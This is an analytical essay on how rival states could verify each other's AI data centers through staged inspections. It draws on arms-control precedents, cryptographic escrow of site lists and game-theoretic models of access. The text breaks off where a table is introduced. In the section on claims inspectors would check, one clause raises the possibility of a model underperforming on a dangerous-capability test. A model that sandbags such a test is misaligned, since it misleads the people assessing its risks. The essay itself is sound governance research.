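# Inspecting AI Data Centers in Stages: Lessons from Arms-Control Confidence-Building Measures

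## Confidence-building measures and what there is to inspect in an AI data center

Staged inspection of AI data centers is a proposed way for rival states to monitor each other's AI work. The most capable AI systems are developed in large buildings full of specialized chips. A government that agreed to limit what it does in those buildings would want some assurance that its rivals were limiting their work too, and inspectors could provide part of it. But inspectors could also learn trade secrets, military secrets, or a building layout useful to a saboteur. The staged approach therefore starts with access so limited that the host has little to lose, and expands it later. European states took a similar approach with their armies from the 1970s on, using confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs). It is still unclear whether access to data centers can start small and grow, and what the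 inspecting state would learn at each step.

### Notice of an exercise, then a visit

From across a border, preparations for a large army exercise look much like preparations for an attack. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum that covers Europe, North America and Central Asia, addresses this problem in its *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999). A country planning an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks must notify all other members in writing at least 42 days ahead, giving the purpose, dates, area and units taking part. At 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, it must also invite up to two observers from each member. The observers get a map, daily briefings and some chance to talk to commanders and soldiers. They may bring their own binoculars and cameras if the host approves them.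 The host decides where they go and may keep restricted sites closed. The *Vienna Document 2011* has since replaced the 1999 text and keeps this pattern.

An arms limit caps or cuts what a state may own or do, whereas a confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM) leaves its forces as they are and makes their behavior easier to predict. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, explains that the first European measures were based on the idea that secrecy breeds suspicion, so a neighbor who hears about a military exercise beforehand is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war.

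Verification is different again, because it requires a promise to check. The US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* defines it as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. Satellites, sensors and inspectors collect data, analysts interpret it, and political leaders decide whether the result amounts to a violation. That decision takes judgment, because the data are seldom conclusive on their own. The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of catching militarily significant violations in time to respond. A treaty can meet that standard even if some small-scale cheating would go undetected.

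The line between CSBMs and verification has moved over time. The 1975 measures included no checks. In 1986, negotiators in Stockholm added "security" to the name and required each country to accept up to three inspections a year on its territory. Zagorski (2024) describes military CSBMs as providing "verified transparency", while Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that confidence-building measures are not themselves meant to be verified. Each description fits some of the measures. For data centers, the useful distinction is whether governments have promised to limit AI. Two governments could exchange tours without such a promise, but checking how chips are used means little until they have agreed which uses break the rules.

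Critics of the early measures also worried that a state could use the notice, and even the invitation to observers, as cover for a surprise attack. Darilek thinks the first generation of measures never solved this problem. A friendly tour of a data center could likewise reassure visitors more than what they saw would justify. The Stockholm rules partly addressed the problem, because a state that turned inspectors away would alert its neighbors by doing so.

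### Who inspects, and on what terms

In the Vienna Document, the host state is the one on whose territory the exercise takes place, even if its own troops don't take part. For data centers, the host state is the state whose data center is being examined, and the inspecting state examines it, either directly or through a body acting on its behalf. Companies own most of the large sites, so a host state would often be promising access to property it doesn't own.

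Inspections usually begin from a declaration, the host's formal statement of its sites, its chips or the work they do. Harack and colleagues explain that this is because declarations are limited in number and make concrete claims about the world. If a host declares forty thousand chips at an address, an inspector can find that claim to be false. Without a declaration, the inspector has nothing to compare the chips with.

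States also monitor each other without consent, through "national technical means". The Congressional Research Service uses this term for monitoring systems that work from outside the other country's territory, such as photographic satellites, radar and electronic surveillance. Governments would run these systems with or without a treaty. SALT II, a US-Soviet nuclear arms agreement of the Cold War, relied largely on them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*. Writers on AI sometimes use the term more broadly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence, since a state can pursue all of these without the other's consent.

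A challenge inspection lets a state that suspects a particular site, declared or not, demand an inspection of it at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the fullest rules. The host state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country's point of entry. Once the team arrives there, the host has up to 36 hours to bring it to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let it inside. In the meantime, inspectors log vehicles leaving the site and may check them. Citizens of the accusing and accused states may not serve on the team.

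Once inside, inspectors work under the rules of managed access. The host may remove papers from desks, drape cloths over equipment, log off computers, or have the inspectors pick a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exchange, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion. The inspectors start with the least intrusive methods that might settle the matter.

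These rules fit a chemical plant better than a data center. An inspector at a plant can still take a wipe sample from a pipe when the computers are logged off, but in a data center the computers are what needs inspecting, so a host that logs them off and covers the racks hides nearly everything of interest. The 108 hours, or four and a half days, also matter more in a data center, because chemicals leave residues, whereas an operator can stop a computing job and overwrite the chips' memory in minutes.

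### From the power line to the chip

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of these sites, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that run specialized AI hardware under a common owner or operator. The buildings must be less than about 10 kilometers apart but need not share a network.

An approaching visitor would notice the power supply first. High-voltage lines run to a substation, sometimes with gas turbines alongside, and transformers lower the voltage for the equipment indoors. Batteries and generators supply power during outages. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the largest tracked site in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, compared with the 800 or so that San Diego draws on average. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, third on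 the list, will cover more land than 450 soccer fields and cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the building needs cooling equipment, which sits in long rows on the roof or beside the walls. This equipment is hard to conceal from above, and its size gives a rough idea of how much heat the building is designed to remove. Outsiders estimate computing power from this, together with permits and company disclosures.

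The halls inside are large, windowless rooms with aisles of racks. A rack is a metal cabinet, about as tall as a tall person or slightly taller, that holds a stack of servers. Each server contains several AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The AI chips are either graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as hardware for drawing images, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Even when the server is open, a visitor may not see the chip because a metal block sits on top of it to draw off heat.

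Very fast links connect the chips within a server or rack, optical fiber and switches connect the racks across a hall, and slower lines lead out of the building. The internal links let thousands of chips work together on one problem. An ordinary data center, which stores email and serves websites, needs these internal links much less. They also matter to inspectors because their traffic carries information about what the chips are doing.

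Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page gives an idea of how much of this an outsider can work out. It estimates the Nebraska site at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, and it lists four types of TPU. It gives the site's user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", so what the hardware is used for is close to a guess.

### Training and inference

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set by training. In training, the chips take a batch of examples, compute the model's predictions, measure the error, and work out how a small change in each weight would reduce it. They pool the results over the links between them, adjust the weights, and repeat the process with new batches for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is a further, usually smaller, round of training that shapes how the model behaves. Inference is using the model to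 answer questions, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

Training a model and answering customers' questions both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which these chips do well. An operator can therefore switch a hall from answering questions to training a new model by loading different software. The racks and the substation look the same afterwards. The next job overwrites the chips' memory, and the finished model fits on a few storage drives.

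Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model produces many attempts at a task and a grader scores them before the weights change, so much of the computation is inference. Instruments might detect differences in power use or network traffic that a visitor would miss. But Harack and colleagues, citing earlier work on cloud providers, caution that it would be very difficult to classify the work reliably, even with substantial data on hardware use and nobody trying to hide anything. Wasil and colleagues conclude that chips would probably have to log their own activity for on-site inspections to catch a forbidden training run.

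States could limit the total number of calculations in one training run, but a violation might take very little time. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ calculations to train, according to Wasil and colleagues. An H100 chip can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ a second. If chips achieve 40 percent of that in use, a site with the equivalent of 199,000 H100s can do about 8 × 10¹⁹ a second. With the whole site working on one training run, it would reach 10²⁵ in about 35 hours. Inspectors who visited once a year would almost certainly miss it.

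### What an inspection might have to support

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of an AI agreement into three questions: whether the declared computing follows the rules, whether the host has accounted for all use of its known data centers, and whether anyone has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. These questions give inspectors five claims to check, listed below in rough order of difficulty.

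1. This site exists. A building that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, and a host that declares one is mostly confirming what satellites and local permits have shown. The list does go out of date quickly, since builders can take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

2. This site holds this many chips. Estimates from power and cooling are loose, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site's power to grow by about two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028 and its computing capacity to grow four and a half times. For a real count somebody has to go in, and the count holds only until the next truck leaves.

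3. No training run above a set size took place. This is a claim about the past, and about something that did not happen. The main approach is compute accounting: work out how much the known chips could have done in a period, subtract the uses the host has declared and the inspectors have checked, and see whether the remainder is big enough for a violation. The 35-hour run above would take up about 5 percent of the site's capacity for a month, or 0.4 percent if the operator spread it over a year. The accounts would have to be at least that exact.

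4. This model passed this test. An agreement might require, for instance, that developers test each new model for how far it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction before they release it widely. Inspectors would need to know that the test was sound, that the model did not underperform on it, and that the model in service is the one that sat the test. The weights are among the host's most valuable secrets, so handing over a copy is not an attractive solution. One could argue about whether this belongs above or below the claim about training runs. It concerns a single known object, which helps. On the other hand, passing usually means lacking some dangerous ability, and Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily show it has a capability and may struggle to show that it does not. Baker and colleagues add that whether a passing score really makes a model safe enough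 is a separate problem, one that verification leaves untouched.

5. No other site exists. Here the inspectors have no address to go to. They would have to rule out every warehouse, bunker and power station in a country, and also the possibility that the host has split a forbidden job among many small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become workable with little loss of efficiency. Fuller access to declared sites helps only indirectly. If inspectors can trace most of the chips a country has made or bought to places they have seen, fewer remain for a hidden site, but chips from a secret factory would never enter the count.

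## Proposals for widening access step by step

The first proposals for confidence-building measures in AI did not cover data centers. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested some for military AI, including an agreement on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave around a rival's forces. Two years later OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the participants' proposals: crisis hotlines, incident reports, published descriptions of models, labels on AI-made content, joint exercises and shared tests. Companies give up fairly little by adopting these measures. Research on making a model safe is largely separate from research on making it more capable, so a company can share its safety tests and keep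 the rest private. A data center is harder to divide this way, because the racks that run the safety tests may also hold the company's best model.

Shoker and colleagues also argue that confidence-building measures can "start small" and grow into formal rules, which helps when the parties don't yet trust each other enough to sign a treaty.

### Two routes to an inspection

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes inspections as the last of five phases. The phases lead to an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Government AI safety institutes start by testing new models. They then set up ways to share data and test together, and governments agree on common standards at international summits. In the fourth phase, the agency begins to check compliance, mostly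 by comparing what companies have published with what they promised, with some trials of remote monitoring. In the fifth, inspectors would conduct trial audits of data centers. They would visit only the largest clusters, and might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

This could take a long time. The IAEA settled its model inspection agreement about thirteen years after it was founded. Belfield also expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to American chip export controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. Only countries that followed the agency's rules could import the most advanced chips. This would give countries that buy their chips abroad a strong reason to join, but a rival that makes its own would have only a weak one, so the plan mostly concerns inspections among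 allies.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start with the United States and China instead. Most of their paper is a draft treaty with strict controls from the outset, but an appendix sketches a slower route to it. The two heads of state would first issue a joint declaration, which might include a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Each country would begin tracking its chips and declare a little of what it found. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centers, and give notice of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits while testing ways to check how chips are used, and the full treaty would follow. Scher and colleagues call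 this scenario hypothetical and don't specifically recommend it.

Neither route includes a test for moving from one stage to the next, which is a large gap. Harack and colleagues observe that how parties phase in an agreement often determines whether it succeeds, because each side fears a sharp shift in power against it. They offer some tools for gradual implementation but leave the design of the phases as an open problem.

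### Five stages

The table below combines the main parts of several proposals into one sequence, which no government has agreed to. The 90-day updates, the 24-hour notice and the limit of 20 challenge inspections a year come from Scher and colleagues. The random choice of racks comes from Belfield, and the terms of the escorted visits follow the Vienna Document. The other frequencies, and all the conditions for moving forward or back, are only suggestions.

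| Stage | Who enters, and how often | What they may do | What would open the next stage | What would justify a step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nobody. The host updates its list yearly at first, later every 90 days | Compare the list with satellite images and other outside information | Both states have delivered two complete lists, with no unexplained gaps | A state leaks its rival's list or stops updating its own |
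| Escorted visits | A few officials or neutral experts, once a year at each of the largest sites | Follow the host's route and ask questions, without measuring or counting | Both states have hosted every visit they promised | A visitor secretly collects data, or one state refuses its turn |
| Inventory inspections | Trained inspectors, several times a year, at sites picked by lot | Choose racks at random, read serial numbers, attach seals | Counts have matched the lists for a year, and the states have agreed on a limit for AI work | Inspectors pass on secrets unrelated to the count |
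| Workload checks | Technicians who install and service instruments, and inspectors who follow up on samples | Take agreed measurements, examine job records, repeat some computations | Both states accept the instruments as accurate and safe | An instrument collects more than the states agreed |
| Challenge inspections and continuous monitoring | Inspectors at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country, plus resident staff or cameras | Enter suspected sites under managed access and watch declared ones without a break | This is the last stage | A state uses challenges to harass or spy |

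The right response to a problem depends on who caused it. If inspectors abuse their access, the host has good reason to reduce it, but access should not be reduced because the host is caught cheating. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore lets the treaty's governing council respond to a violation with additional monitoring. Without a rule like this, a host with something to hide could use a dispute over an inspector's conduct to return to providing only annual lists. Reducing access also can't undo earlier disclosures, since inspectors will remember what they saw.

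The argument for early visits is that a person walking past a rack learns little from it. Harack and colleagues say this is not true of advanced weapons or cutting-edge factory equipment, where a glance can reveal a lot, and they advise states to keep their AI data centers away from sites that have either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 survey, is more cautious about visits. It rates on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive, and video walkthroughs directed by an auditor as moderately effective and somewhat less invasive. A host worried about intrusion might therefore begin with video.

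Other parts of the order are debatable too. European states accepted inspections on demand in 1986, even though they had not agreed to limit their forces, so challenge inspections could perhaps come much sooner. Workload checks are harder to move earlier because they require an agreed limit.

### Sealing a list of 40 sites

Even the first stage is hard to accept for a host that regards its list of sites as a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way for a state to commit to a complete list and reveal it a piece at a time. The intended application was North Korea's nuclear weapons. Suppose a host state has 40 AI data centers and is willing to open five to inspectors this year.

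1. The host writes a numbered record for each site, giving its coordinates, purpose and number of chips. It adds a long random number of its own, so that nobody can guess the contents by trial and error. It also adds a random number from the inspecting state, which proves that the host completed the record after receiving that number.

2. The host puts each record through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code. Anyone with the record can compute its code. Working back from the code to the record is infeasible, and so is finding a second record with the same code.

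3. The host joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results, and continues until a single code remains. With 24 blank records to bring the total to 64, this takes six rounds. The host gives the final code to the inspecting state. This is a cryptographic commitment: it fixes the contents of all 40 records and reveals none of them.

4. The two states draw five numbers from 1 to 40, using a source of randomness that neither controls. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests public random number generators for a similar scheme, in which a state shows that selected missile silos are empty.

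5. Suppose 17 comes up. The host hands over record 17, along with the six other codes needed to get from that record to the final code. The inspecting state repeats the hashing. If it arrives at the same final code, record 17 is the one the host sealed at the start. The contents of the other 39 records stay secret.

6. Inspectors go to site 17 and compare the building with the record.

The host can also seal parts of a record separately. It might reveal the location when the record's number is selected, and the chip count only just before the inspectors arrive.

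Five randomly chosen visits are fairly likely to expose a host that lies about much of its list, but unlikely to expose one that lies about a single important site. If one of the 40 records is false, a random draw of five will include it 12.5 percent of the time. The chance of drawing at least one false record rises to about 43 percent if four are false and about 78 percent if ten are. The visits would be less effective still if the host chose their order. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to do so, beginning with places that outsiders already know about.

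A site that the host left off the list would never be drawn for inspection. Philippe and colleagues therefore make a sealed record for every point on a map grid, including the empty ones. Their grid for North Korea has 151,200 points, about a mile apart. When the inspecting state suspects a particular place, it names the point, and the host must prove whether its declaration includes a site there. If it does, the site can be inspected when its turn comes; otherwise, the host has to accept a special inspection. An equally fine grid over the contiguous United States would have about five million points, which a computer can handle easily. But naming a point shows the host which places the inspecting state has been watching.

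Escrow suits North Korea's warheads better than data centers. The North Korean example assumes a freeze, in which the state agrees not to move anything between sites. AI companies install new chips all the time, so a list sealed in January would be partly wrong by December. The host can seal a new list every few months and sign it together with the code of the previous one, which prevents it from disowning or replacing an old list. But inspectors who open five sites a year would still need eight years to see all 40, and most of the chips would have changed by then. The addresses of the largest sites are already public, so escrow would mainly protect chip counts and the locations of smaller or military sites.

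Each state also has to trust the hash function. Researchers have broken older ones, producing two different documents with the same code. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each state propose a function it trusts and that the states combine the two, so that the result is secure if either function is.

### Delays, exemptions and outside inspectors

Once the host has sealed its list, the two states can negotiate how long it stays sealed. Harack and colleagues suggest starting with a long delay and gradually shortening it to nothing. A host might open its records after a year at first, then after six months, and eventually with no delay. A year-old chip count reveals little about a country's present strength, so it is easier to share, though a lie can also go unnoticed for a year. That may be tolerable for an inventory, but it is much worse for a workload check, because a large site could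 finish a forbidden training run in two days and have the model in use long before anyone checked.

A second concession is to exempt a limited number of sites or computing jobs from some of the checks, and to reduce that number over time. Governments would presumably use these exemptions for military and intelligence work. Harack and colleagues point out that the requests themselves hint at how much of a country's computing goes to its armed forces. The limit should probably apply to chips rather than sites, because even one small exempt building could hide a training run as large as the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Belfield puts that run at 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which about 1,600 H100s could complete in a year on the assumptions used earlier for the Omaha site.

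States can also change who does the inspecting. A neutral third party might carry out the first inspections, with the inspecting state's staff taking over as the host gets used to being inspected. Escrow could ease the change. The inspecting state's staff would write reports from the start, but their government would receive them only after a delay that would shrink over the years. If no suitable third party exists yet, Harack and colleagues would allow the reverse order, with the two states inspecting each other until an international body is ready.

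Such a body would have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors at the existing nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors might need a senior engineer's expertise to judge whether a computing job broke the rules, though not to count chips.

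### The case against going slowly

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, takes nearly the opposite approach. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². The controls cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

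Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country must find all such groups and gather them into declared facilities. Large data centers can stay where they are, and owners keep their chips. Each country also submits a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Moving chips afterwards requires 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. On-site verification is continuous from the beginning. If it can't establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

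Scher and colleagues considered a more gradual version. Countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and progressively smaller sites after that. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

Scher and colleagues' figures on technical progress give a stronger argument against moving slowly. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If two states took five years to work through the five stages, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 240, and a job that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 400. They think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and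 expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Even if every stage went well, inspectors could therefore end up watching the wrong buildings. The draft restricts research on better training methods for the same reason.

They also doubt that anything short of physical access would work today. They estimate that monitoring features built into chips are two to five years from being secure against a capable state that cheats in secret, so waiting for them would mean going without reliable checks until then.

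Moving this fast is a lot to ask of the host, because the register is exactly the list of targets that escrow is meant to protect. Scher and colleagues even count it as an advantage that gathering chips together makes them easier to disable, and their treaty allows sabotage or seizure as a last resort against a state that pursues superintelligence. The 120-day deadline is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, because a government that expects the treaty can hide chips during the negotiations.

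A more basic flaw is that the challenge inspections require consensus on a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The paper concedes that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist today, which is why it includes the slower route.

### Instruments first, visitors second

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would begin with continuous monitoring and use visits as a backup. A new international organization would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, plus any measurements operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit when the data showed an anomaly or a member state asked, and would make routine visits to the most important sites. The design is partly based on past treaties, in which international inspectorates relied on remote monitoring far more than states inspecting each other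 did.

The best argument for this order is speed, because a meter on the power line would record a two-day training run that fell between annual visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now, but says they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Hosts may also accept instruments more easily than people, because the host can examine the data before it leaves the building.

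The design by Andersson Sundén and colleagues also avoids the veto in the MIRI draft. A sufficiently strange pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. They argue that formal challenges have gone unused when the suspected state had a powerful protector. But they leave open how to set the trigger so that it catches violations without repeatedly sending inspectors to innocent hosts at short notice. This is hard because legitimate work can look much like a violation.

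An organization can gather grid and export data without entering a data center. Instruments closer to the chips require visits, because someone has to install them and return to check that they still work. Belfield's plan also puts remote monitoring before inspections, and the inspectors' main job is to look for tampering. Two rivals that preferred instruments to visitors would still need a few early visits, at least to agree on where to put the instruments.

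## Theories of why states grant or refuse access

A host has to weigh what an inspection proves against what else the inspectors learn, whether it starts with instruments or visitors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this problem formally. Coe and Vaynman argue that two states seldom agree to stop an arms race, even though both would save money, because of a transparency-security trade-off. Access that proves a state is complying can also show its rival where it is weak. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each state fears the other would cheat in secret. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the trade-off is why a state won't remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

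### Enough access, but not too much

The model has two players, a host state that might arm and an inspecting state that might monitor it. In each round the inspecting state either takes some costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers to settle their dispute. The host decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to arm in secret. Arming costs money and may take several rounds to succeed. If it succeeds, the host can demand a better settlement. Until then the inspecting state may detect the arming, and is more likely to do so if the host is open to monitoring. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm and monitor each other, which is closer to the situation in AI.

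An agreement survives only if it meets two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the host must expect to lose at least as much from cheating as it would gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given round, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. G is how much better off the host would be with the new weapons than if its rival caught and punished it. S is what the two states gain because the agreement prevents an arms race or a war, so it is also the largest reward the inspecting state can offer and later withdraw. The discount factor, δ, is how much the next round counts compared with this one.

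For example, suppose that δ is 0.9 and that costs and benefits are measured in units of the disputed issues' value for one round. A secret effort costs 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of success, success is worth 4 to the host, and the agreement saves 1. Monitoring then has to catch at least 61 percent of attempts in each round.

The security requirement sets an upper limit on access. Inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Suppose that without inspections a conflict would be worth 5 to the inspecting state and 4 to the host. With the figures above, the agreement fails once inspections raise the conflict's value to the inspecting state above about 5.3. If the host's prospects worsen as much as its rival's improve, the detection rate it has to accept also rises, to about 69 percent at that limit. These numbers are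 invented, but they show how narrow the acceptable range can be, since the host has to let inspectors catch about two attempts in three while improving its rival's military prospects by no more than 6 percent.

The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of access would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical cases, of which Iraq is the most troubling for anyone designing inspections. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency that both hid the weapons programs and ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials mostly took the obstruction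 as a sign of guilt.

Britain had a different reason to refuse inspections between the world wars. The Admiralty worried that inspectors would find out how small its stocks of war material were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers still limited battleships, because spies and newspapers could count those without inspections. A government that keeps inspectors out of a data center might be hiding a violation, an intelligence program, or how many of its chips don't work.

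The cases are good evidence that governments consider the trade-off, but weaker evidence of how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety and had much less access to internal Soviet discussions than to American ones. Their model also assumes that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, which fits AI poorly. They say a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change the results much, but the rate could be high where permitted inference resembles forbidden training.

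### Where data centers fall

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point to two properties that make the trade-off worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When they are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When both use it widely, a close look reveals more about things outside the inspection's purpose.

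Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how widely the technology is used. By the 1970s long-range missiles sat in silos and looked unlike space rockets, and they had few uses, so the superpowers could limit them without inspections. Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they are isolated from most other military and industrial activity, and states have accepted inspectors there. Satellites became both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and American officials thought that inspections close enough to determine its purpose would expose too much. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI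 to fall into the dead zone too.

Vaynman and Volpe's data set covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them but leaves out components such as microprocessors, so placing data centers on the scales of distinguishability and integration requires some inference. A large AI data center is easy to recognize, but its purpose isn't. Vaynman and Volpe count the speed of conversion from civilian to military use as part of distinguishability, and a data center that can switch uses by loading new software is about as hard to distinguish on that measure as anything could be. Integration is also high, since one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*. He places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology, because the buildings, power supply and chips are at least large and physical.

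This placement could change in two ways. Governments could keep military computing in separate buildings, which would make commercial sites more like isolated nuclear plants. They could also limit all training runs above a certain size, military or civilian, so that nobody had to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to spot, but the economic cost would probably have been too high. A broad limit on training would be less drastic, but the inspecting state would still have to tell large training runs from everything else.

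Harack and colleagues object that forecasts like Vaynman and Volpe's did not examine privacy-preserving technology. They propose that equipment in the host's data center produce cryptographic commitments to the code and data in use. A neutral data center, built and inspected by both states, would later receive the sealed code and data, confirm that they matched the commitments, test them against the rules and release only the result. The commitments could come from security features already in some AI chips or from new devices on the network.

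In Coe and Vaynman's model, this would raise the chance of detection without helping the inspecting state in a war. It would also answer Vaynman and Volpe, because the inspecting state could check data centers without seeing much, even though they would remain as hard to distinguish and as widely used as before. But the approach depends on equipment that nobody has yet shown to be secure against a determined state, and Harack and colleagues expect that regulating data-center computing this way would take several years of serious work. Inspectors would still have to examine the hardware in person, and they could not check hidden sites.

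### The case for small steps

None of this explains how two hostile states get from no access to some. During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT). One state takes a small conciliatory step without waiting for negotiations, announces it publicly and invites the other to respond. If the other does, the next step can be larger. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports some of his examples, including withdrawing from some foreign bases and changing the American early-warning system to show the Soviets that no first strike was coming.

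Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from the US Pacific Northwest, quotes the six rules in Osgood's 1962 book. Steps should grow in risk only as the other side reciprocates, vary in type and place, be unexpected, reflect a sincere aim, include a public invitation to respond, and continue for a considerable time even without a response. A fixed sequence of data center inspections follows the first rule but breaks several others, because it is predictable, is confined to one field, and stops when the other side stops. A government would follow Osgood's idea more closely by opening a data center to its rival's experts without first asking for anything in return.

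Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* says each step must be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the other side that something has changed. The standard example is President Kennedy's halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which he announced in a speech in June 1963. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, stopped production of strategic bombers five days later, and within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed on a hotline. The exchange slowed by autumn. West Germany objected, an American election was approaching, and the Soviets had begun to propose steps of their own, which Washington hadn't planned for. The exchange wasn't a proper test of Osgood's method. Neither side gave up anything that closed off a future option, and Kennedy's national security adviser later said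 that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a simpler argument for small steps. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, he imagines two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives the same. Whoever pays first may lose the money. If they divide the sum into many small payments, each can test the other while risking no more than one installment. Each can also see that cheating would end a series of exchanges worth more than a single payment.

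Small concessions may reveal little about what the other party will do when more is at stake. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a gesture reassures only if an untrustworthy state would find it too risky to imitate, while a trustworthy one would still accept the risk. A guided tour of a data center probably fails this test, because a government planning to cheat could host one as easily as an honest government.

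Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) models a partnership in which the stakes start low and rise, and each partner is unsure whether the other intends to cooperate or betray. Trustworthy partners can build up to full cooperation even if they begin very pessimistic about each other, as long as the stakes start small enough.

### Two states and five stages

The table below applies this reasoning to the five stages of access, using invented figures. In it, two states spend a year at each of the first four stages and then remain at the last. The yearly benefit is what each state gains from knowing more about its rival and being less likely to overreact. The one-time gain is what a state could get, on top of that year's benefit, by cheating or by walking away with what it has learned. Cooperation ends once a state does either. Each year counts for 80 percent as much as the year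 before it, partly because governments are impatient and partly because the agreement might collapse for unrelated reasons.

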